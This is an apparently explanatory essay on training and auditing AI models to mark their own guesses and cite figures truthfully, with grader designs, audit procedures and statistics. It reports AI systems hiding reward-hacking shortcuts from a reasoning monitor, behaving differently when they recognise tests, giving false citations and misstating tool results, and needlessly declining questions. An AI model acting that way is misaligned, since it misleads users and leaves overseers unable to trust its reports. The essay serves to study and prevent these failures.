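Traces can supply many of the labels. The developer runs the assistant on ordinary requests and has a program match each figure to the trace. Figures without a match, such as the $90 for labour, get the label "no source". The developer then corrects the marks in the answer and uses the corrected answer as a training example.

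The program must distinguish what a tool returned from what the model typed into it. If the model writes `labour = 90` in code, the trace contains a 90, but the number still came from the model. Without this distinction, the model could make any guess look sourced by passing it through a calculator.

Removing the source gives the developer more control. For the electricity price, one question can produce three training examples:

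| What the assistant can read | Correct treatment of the price |
|---|---|
| The electricity company's page | Cite the page |
| The same page with the price deleted | Mark the price as having no source |
| No page | Mark the price as having no source |

The second version matters most. A model that cites the page whenever one is open would fail only that version and still score 67% overall, so the developer should report each version's results separately. This mistake is likely because the question and the page would both name the town even with the price gone, and van Dort and Heuss found that such a match can prompt a citation.

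Using the same question in all three versions also prevents the model from learning that electricity prices are always quoted and labour costs are always guesses. The developer can add a fourth version with a false price on the page, to penalise unfaithful citations.

The trace can't separate recalled figures from estimates, so the developer needs another way to label them. To get clear examples of estimates, the developer can ask the model about an invented town or about statistics calculated from unpublished data. To get clear examples of recall, a developer with access to the training data can choose facts that appear there many times and that the model repeats reliably with no document open. Uncertain cases should keep the label "no source", because forcing a choice between the two would train the model to claim knowledge of its own memory that it may not have.

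### Scoring the mark and the number separately

The grader should score the number and the mark separately, because a wrong guess can still be marked truthfully. If the contractor charges $140, "$90, my own guess" and "$90 (supplier's price list)" are equally poor estimates, but the first should score higher because its mark is accurate and the second's citation is false.

If a grader gives a point only when both the guess and its mark are right, it rewards marking least when the guess is likely to be wrong, which is when the mark matters most. Suppose the labour guess has a 20% chance of being close enough to count as right. An accurate mark then earns only 0.2 points on average, which cancels the 0.2-point bonus for sounding confident. If the grader scores the mark separately, an accurate mark earns a full point whether or not the guess is right.

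Separate scores also reward searching over guessing. A marked guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 1.2 points on average. If a published value exists and the model is 95% likely to copy it correctly, looking it up and citing it earns an average of 1.95. The model therefore gains by searching unless training deducts more than 0.75 points for the time the search takes.

### The sourcing rules in DUET

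Developers can also improve instructions automatically, without changing the model itself. In Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, one agent does a task, a second grades the result, and a third rewrites the instructions of one or the other in alternate rounds. For a set of finance questions, both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and started with no instructions. By the end, the first agent had detailed rules about where its figures came from:

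- List every important figure the answer needs before searching.
- Keep an "evidence ledger" that records each number exactly as it appears on a page the agent has read, together with that page.
- Write the answer from the ledger. Leave out any other figure or label it as an unverified estimate.
- Never cite a page that appeared in the search results but failed to load.
- Before calling a figure unverified, check the pages again in case one of them contains it.
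- Don't claim that all the figures are confirmed unless the ledger covers every one.

With the ledger, the agent records a figure's source when it finds the figure, rather than trying to remember it later. The rule about checking the pages again helps keep the agent from marking figures as guesses needlessly. Another rule bars the agent from settling for an estimate while it could still find the real figure, so that it doesn't use the label as an excuse to stop searching.

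The rules count both recalled figures and estimates as unverified estimates "from general knowledge", so the 4,000 hours and the $90 for labour would get the same label. This simplification is sensible as long as nobody can reliably tell recalled figures from estimates.

The agent's average score on the finance questions rose from 92.8 to 96.5 out of 100. A language model based these scores on seven qualities, including clarity, depth and citations, so they don't show how often the agent labelled its estimates correctly. The rules may also draw partly on published advice, because the agent that wrote them had instructions to search the web for current practice.

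A developer could use such rules to produce the first training examples. The assistant would answer thousands of questions with the rules in its instructions, and a program would check the marks against the traces. The developer would then train the model on the answers that passed, with the rules removed from the instructions. The model would start reinforcement learning with some practice at writing marks.

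### A separate place to admit a guess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions. The grader scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. When the model hid a failing in its answer, it often disclosed it in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

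In the streetlight example, the application could ask the model to list every figure in its answer that has no source. During training, a program would check the list against the trace. In use, the application could put a mark beside each listed figure, since the council would be unlikely to read a separate confession.

The application should ask for the list straight after the answer, because the models in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment became much worse at recognising their own words later in the conversation. A model also can't confess more than it can detect about itself, so the trace is still better evidence for any figure it covers.

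### Marks on everything, or only where the grader looks

A grader that penalises missing marks but not needless ones teaches the model to mark every figure. In the streetlight answer, eight of the eleven figures come from the model or depend on its guesses. Marking all eleven would still get a perfect score from this grader, and the council would receive something like the overmarked version. Wu and colleagues' model similarly declined questions that it would have lost nothing by answering.

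The developer can control this by setting a price for each type of mistake. If a missing mark costs *M* and a needless one costs *N*, a model that is unsure about a figure does best to mark it when the chance that it needs a mark is greater than

*N* / (*M* + *N*)

If the penalty is 1 for a missing mark and 0.5 for a needless one, the model should mark any figure that has more than a one in three chance of needing a mark. If there is no penalty for needless marks, it should mark every figure.

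A model can also learn to mark only the guesses that the grader checks. If the grader looks only for dollar amounts, the model may mark the labour cost but not the hours of use. If the grader looks only for digits, it will miss "about four thousand hours". The grader should cover numbers in words, percentages, dates, table cells and the inputs to calculations. The developer should also keep some types of figure out of training and test whether the model marks those too.

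A learned grader can miss bare guesses too. Gao and colleagues tested theirs on 78 pairs of finance answers in which the worse answer had more citations. Its agreement with the reference scores rose from 67.9% to 75.0% during optimisation, but extra citations could still hide weaker evidence in many cases. Where a trace exists, extra citations are less likely to mislead an ordinary program that looks up each number.

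### When admitting a guess costs points

The most damaging mistake is to penalise a model for labelling a guess rather than for guessing. The finance grader that DUET produced counts an important figure as a defect if the answer flags it as estimated or unverified. The same rule covers a figure cited to a page that the agent never retrieved, so an honest label and a false citation count as the same kind of defect. The grader does treat honest caveats about undisclosed data as a strength. But when the two rules conflict, an agent could gain by leaving out the label if the grader doesn't detect the guess.

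Google saw a penalty of this kind go wrong during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

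During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs reflect the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

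In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. Mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning isn't the same as marking a guess in an answer, but the incentive is similar. If labeling a figure "my own guess" lowers the score, the model can avoid the penalty by finding a source, leaving out the figure or deleting the label, and deleting the label is easiest.

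A developer can prevent this by hiding the marks from the grader that judges helpfulness. The model would write each mark inside a tag, and a program would remove the tagged words before the answer reaches that grader. A separate program would check the marks against the trace. Marked and bare guesses would then get the same helpfulness score, so the 0.2 bonus would disappear. Marking would earn a higher score on average whenever the checker had any chance of catching a bare guess. If the assistant guessed a number it could have looked up, the grader should deduct the same number of points whether or not the guess was marked.

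## Auditing whether the marks are true

A developer who has trained an assistant to mark its guesses still has to find out whether it does so for real users. High training scores are weak evidence, because the model may have learned to mark only the figures the grader checks. An audit compares the marks users saw with separate evidence of where the figures came from.

### The procedure

An audit of marks has six steps:

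1. Draw conversations at random from ordinary use and remove anything that identifies the user.
2. List every figure in the assistant's answers, including numbers in words and in table cells, with its unit and what it measures.
3. Hide the marks and citations, and label each figure's origin from the trace.
4. Have a second person label a share of the figures without seeing the first person's labels.
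5. Compare the labels with the marks and citations that users saw.
6. Find true values for as many of the marked guesses as possible, and score the guesses against them.

Test questions cover only the situations their writers thought of, so the audit should start from ordinary conversations. A developer can use these even for a model that isn't out yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI cuts off a real ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. The study left out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. An audit of marks should include them, because uploaded files are an obvious source of quoted figures.

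Replaying a conversation can give the wrong result if the tools behave differently from the live ones. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live product had 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the two set-ups. The behaviour also matters for step 3, because the trace would record browser use when the number came from arithmetic, so labellers should read what each tool received and returned.

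The marks stay hidden in step 3 because someone who has just read "supplier's price list" may accept a weak match in the trace. The trace doesn't show whether the assistant recalled a figure or estimated it, so the audit counts both kinds as guesses, along with judgement figures. It leaves out common knowledge, such as the number of watts in a kilowatt. A guess counts as marked if the answer says that the figure is the assistant's own or has no source.

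A figure can have a true citation and still mislead. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, describes a ChatGPT answer which said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. The 25 and the 219 are both quoted figures, so the auditor should record this error separately from false marks.

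Step 4 shows how far to trust the labels. Suppose two people each sort the same 100 figures into guesses and other figures. The first finds 24 guesses and the second finds 26, but they have only 20 in common. Their labels match for 90 of the 100 figures, mostly easy cases that neither of them called a guess. *Cohen's kappa* allows for matches that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

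Here *p*ₒ is the share of matching labels, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, 0.24 × 0.26 + 0.76 × 0.74 = 0.625. Kappa is therefore 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two people should discuss the ten mismatches, clarify the instructions and try again on a new batch.

The auditor's arithmetic and copying also need a second check. At one stage, Williams and colleagues recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 267.7, which made their method look better than it was.

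Step 6 applies only to guesses whose true value somebody can find, such as a labour cost that later appears on an invoice. Where the assistant gave ranges, the auditor can calculate how often they contained the true value. The auditor should also count the marked guesses for which the assistant could have looked up the value.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor collects 500 figures. The traces show that 120 are guesses and 200 are quoted. The other 180 are users' own figures, computed figures and common knowledge. This is what users saw beside the guesses and the quoted figures:

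| Origin | Marked as a guess | Bare | Cited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 78 | 30 | 12 | 120 |
| Quoted | 14 | 0 | 186 | 200 |

Four rates follow from the table:

| Rate | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked guesses | 78 / 120 | 65% | 56% to 73% |
| Bare guesses | 30 / 120 | 25% | 18% to 33% |
| Cited guesses | 12 / 120 | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| Needless marks | 14 / 200 | 7% | 4% to 11% |

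The intervals allow for the luck of the draw. A simple way to get the third one is to add two figures to the cited guesses and two to the other guesses, which gives 14 out of 124, or *p* = 0.113. The interval is then

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 124)

or about 6% to 17%. This is a rounded version of the Agresti–Coull method, which works better for small percentages than the usual textbook formula.

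The formula treats the guesses as independent, but several often come from the same answer, and an assistant that attaches a false citation to one may do the same to the next. If each answer contributes three guesses with a correlation of 0.3, the 120 guesses are equivalent to 120 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 75 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 5% to 19%. Adding conversations narrows it more than adding guesses from the same answers.

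Finding no cited guesses at all wouldn't prove that the assistant never produces them. With none among 120 independent guesses, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation of this limit.)

Labelling mistakes matter most for the rarest errors. If the labellers overlooked the right line in the trace for 3% of the quoted figures, they would wrongly count six figures as guesses. Those six would probably have citations, so half of the 12 cited guesses could be labelling mistakes. A second person should check all 12, however many of the other figures are labelled twice.

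The developer needs to know what share of guesses get a citation, but readers care more about what share of citations they can trust. Of the 198 cited figures in the table, 12 (6%) are guesses. Of the 92 figures marked as guesses, the assistant had looked up 14 (15%).

### Why a cited guess is worse than a bare one

A $90 guess with no citation, beside two cited prices, at least looks unsourced. If the assistant wrongly cites the supplier's price list for it, the council will probably assume that somebody charges $90 and copy both the number and the citation into its minutes. Someone would have to open the list and read all of it to discover the mistake, and few people in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked even one citation.

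A single accuracy score hides this difference. Suppose the assistant handled the other 180 figures correctly. It then made 56 mistakes (30 + 12 + 14) in 500 figures and scores 88.8%. Two very different assistants could get the same score:

| Assistant | Bare guesses | Cited guesses | Needless marks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 30 | 12 | 14 | 88.8% |
| One that cites every guess it doesn't mark | 0 | 42 | 14 | 88.8% |
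| One that marks every guess and too many quoted figures | 0 | 0 | 56 | 88.8% |

The second assistant gives false sources for 35% of its guesses. The third wastes its readers' time but never presents a guess as a fact. A developer should set a separate limit for each rate, with the strictest limit on guesses given false sources. The assistant in the example clearly fails a 2% limit, but the sample is too small to tell whether it meets a 10% limit.

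### The limits of automatic detectors

Even a fairly accurate detector of cited figures that came from memory would raise mostly false alarms when such figures are rare.

Suppose 8% of cited figures came from memory, about the share that Abbas and colleagues found for one small model, and a detector is right 80% of the time on both kinds of figure. For 1,000 cited figures, the results would be:

| Where the figure came from | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
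|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| The cited page | 184 | 736 | 920 |
| Total | 248 | 752 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the 248 alarms, or 26%, are true. The detector is wrong equally often on both kinds of figure, but there are 11.5 times as many figures from the page as from memory, so most of its alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be true, it would have to correctly classify 93% of the figures from the page while still catching 80% of those from memory.

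Such a detector can still save work. An auditor who investigates only the alarms checks 248 figures instead of 1,000 and finds four-fifths of the figures that came from memory. With fewer figures to check, the slower test of putting a false value in the page and asking again becomes more practical.

The auditor can also estimate the overall rate without knowing which alarms are true. If *a* is the share of figures that raise an alarm, *s* is the share of figures from memory that the detector catches and *c* is the share of figures from the page that it correctly passes, the rate is

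(*a* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.248 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 8%. But the result is very sensitive to *c*. If the auditor used 0.78 instead of 0.80, the estimate would fall to 4.8%. The auditor therefore needs to measure the detector's accuracy on the same kind of figures, rather than take it from a paper that tested dates in encyclopedia articles.

### What existing audits measure

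Several published audits cover part of this ground, but none of those below compares marks with traces figure by figure.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short scoring guide, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking these totals too seriously, because they don't reflect how important or common each situation is.

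This test would catch an unmarked guess only if one of the conversations invited a guess and its scoring guide mentioned the mark. OpenAI could add such a case, because the conversations can include tool output. For example, the model could receive a supplier's price list with no labour cost, and fail if it gives a labour cost and cites the list as the source.

Williams and colleagues measured behaviour in live conversations. For every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, graders found 322 with fabricated facts, 247 that concealed uncertainty and 207 that misstated what a tool returned or invented a tool result. A fabricated fact counts only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the information isn't true, so a "$90" that the reasoning doesn't comment on wouldn't count. The rates also cover all replies, including those without numbers, so they don't measure what share of guesses lacks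 a mark.

Counting citations is easier, but an auditor learns little from it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of the questions right. Gemini 3 Pro cited one in only 84.7% but got 93.7% right. Across the six chatbots, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31. With so few chatbots, it would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

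A model can cite its source accurately and still give a wrong answer. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model used the 10% to 12% given in English-language shipping reports, while the BBC's Hindi service gave 7%. Because the model quoted its number from a source, the answer would pass an audit of marks, so developers also need to audit whether answers are correct.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) come closer to checking individual figures. They asked four assistants about 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation, then had a language model split each answer into small factual statements. For each statement, a program retrieved the five most relevant passages from the pages the assistant had cited, and the language model judged whether the passages supported the statement.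 The share of supported statements ranged from 74% for Qwen Chat to 86% for Perplexity.

This method would usually, and correctly, count a bare $90 as unsupported. But it compares uncited text with every source in the conversation, so a page that mentions $90 for something similar might make the figure count as supported. The method also gives no credit for marking a guess: "$90, my own guess" would either be left out of the score as an opinion or count as unsupported.

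For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The share was 72% for Gemini and at most 24% for each of the others. Finland's Yle complained of "ceremonial citations" that give an impression of research without supporting the claims.

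The journalists' criteria would catch many unmarked guesses. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* counts a key claim as a failure if it has no source or if the cited source doesn't contain it. In one case, ChatGPT gave precise numbers for China's exports, many of which appeared in neither of its two sources. The toolkit also asks assistants to separate their own statements from what they took from others, which is close to requiring them to show where each claim came from.

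Each journalist gave one sourcing rating to a whole answer, so an answer with one invented number and another with six could both get "significant issues". The broadcasters' teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had rated significant. An audit of marks should also recheck some answers that passed, because the first reviewer may have missed a false citation.

This is how each audit would treat the labour cost in the streetlight answer:

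| Audit | $90 with no mark or citation | $90 with the supplier's list cited |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Wolfe | Caught only if a test case covers it | Caught only if a test case covers it |
| Williams and colleagues | Caught only if the model's reasoning gives it away | Possibly caught as a misstated tool result |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Not scored, because there is no known right answer | Not scored, for the same reason |
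| Vykopal and colleagues | Usually caught | Usually caught |
| EBU | Caught if the journalist considers it a key claim | Caught if the journalist checks the list |

### Models that recognise a test

A model may mark its guesses more carefully when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Often the format alone, such as an exam-style question, was enough to identify a test.

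OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. The effect is hard to track because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model recognises tests less often, or only that it mentions them less.

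None of this research covered marks. An auditor can measure the effect on them by asking the same kinds of question in written tests and in replayed conversations. If the assistant marks 90% of its guesses in the tests and 65% in the replays, the developer should report the 65%.

### Judges that share the model's errors

Using a language model as the judge makes a large audit affordable, but the judge may miss the same errors as the assistant. If both learned from similar text that labour costs about $90 a lamp, the judge may accept that number without checking that it appears in the price list.

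*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the rules their makers had published, mainly using a judge model from the same company, and found consistent gaps. A failure in such a test is strong evidence because even the company's own model flagged it, but a pass is weaker evidence because both models may have misread the rule in the same way.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they always make the same errors.

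Agreement between judges also depends on the task. Suzgun and colleagues had models from three companies compare free-text answers with the known right answer, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them. When three models had to decide why an answer was wrong, for instance because the search failed or the chatbot misread its source, they all agreed in only 54.5% of cases. Deciding where a figure came from is more like the second task, so an ordinary program should compare the digits with the trace and leave the judge to decide whether the quantity is the same.

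The auditor should also test the judge on planted errors. The auditor could take 100 answers that people have checked, move a citation onto a guess in 50 of them, and leave the rest unchanged. The results would show how many false citations the judge misses and how many true ones it rejects. Guo and Wolfe did something similar with their scoring guides, trying each one on sample responses that people had already labelled as following or breaking the Spec.

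### What outside auditors need

An outside auditor usually sees only the answer and its links. The auditor can find a cited page that doesn't contain the number, provided the page hasn't changed since the assistant opened it, but can't tell whether a bare figure came from an uploaded file, an earlier conversation or the model itself. Some links are also hard to check, such as the redirect addresses returned by the Gemini models, which Suzgun and colleagues couldn't trace automatically to the underlying pages.

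OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that outside auditors also have less access to ordinary conversations than developers do. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. For deception and similar behaviour, hiding the model's reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't significant. WildChat may be an even poorer substitute in an audit of marks, because it predates many of the search tools that produce quoted figures today.

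When traces are missing, auditors can use a developer's programming interface to give the model their own search tool and documents, and record everything it receives. If none of the documents contains a labour cost, any labour cost in the answer came from the model. This tests the model without the company's own search system, instructions and display, so it can't show what users of the finished product see.

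To audit the product itself, outsiders need the developer to provide:

- a random sample of conversations that the auditor, not the developer, selects
- the complete trace for each, with copies of web pages as they were at the time
- the answer as the user saw it, with its marks and links
- the version of the model and the date

These records contain private material, so the auditor may have to work on the company's own systems and take away only the totals. Users could also volunteer their conversations, but volunteers may not ask typical questions.

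Developers could publish more without giving anyone access. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that they report test results for each behaviour in their specifications, including "Express uncertainty", or explain why they haven't tested it. It also recommends that they report serious violations. For marks, a developer could publish the four rates for each model, along with how many figures each rate is based on and how it chose the conversations. It could also report incidents, such as an invented price that ended up in a public budget with a citation attached.
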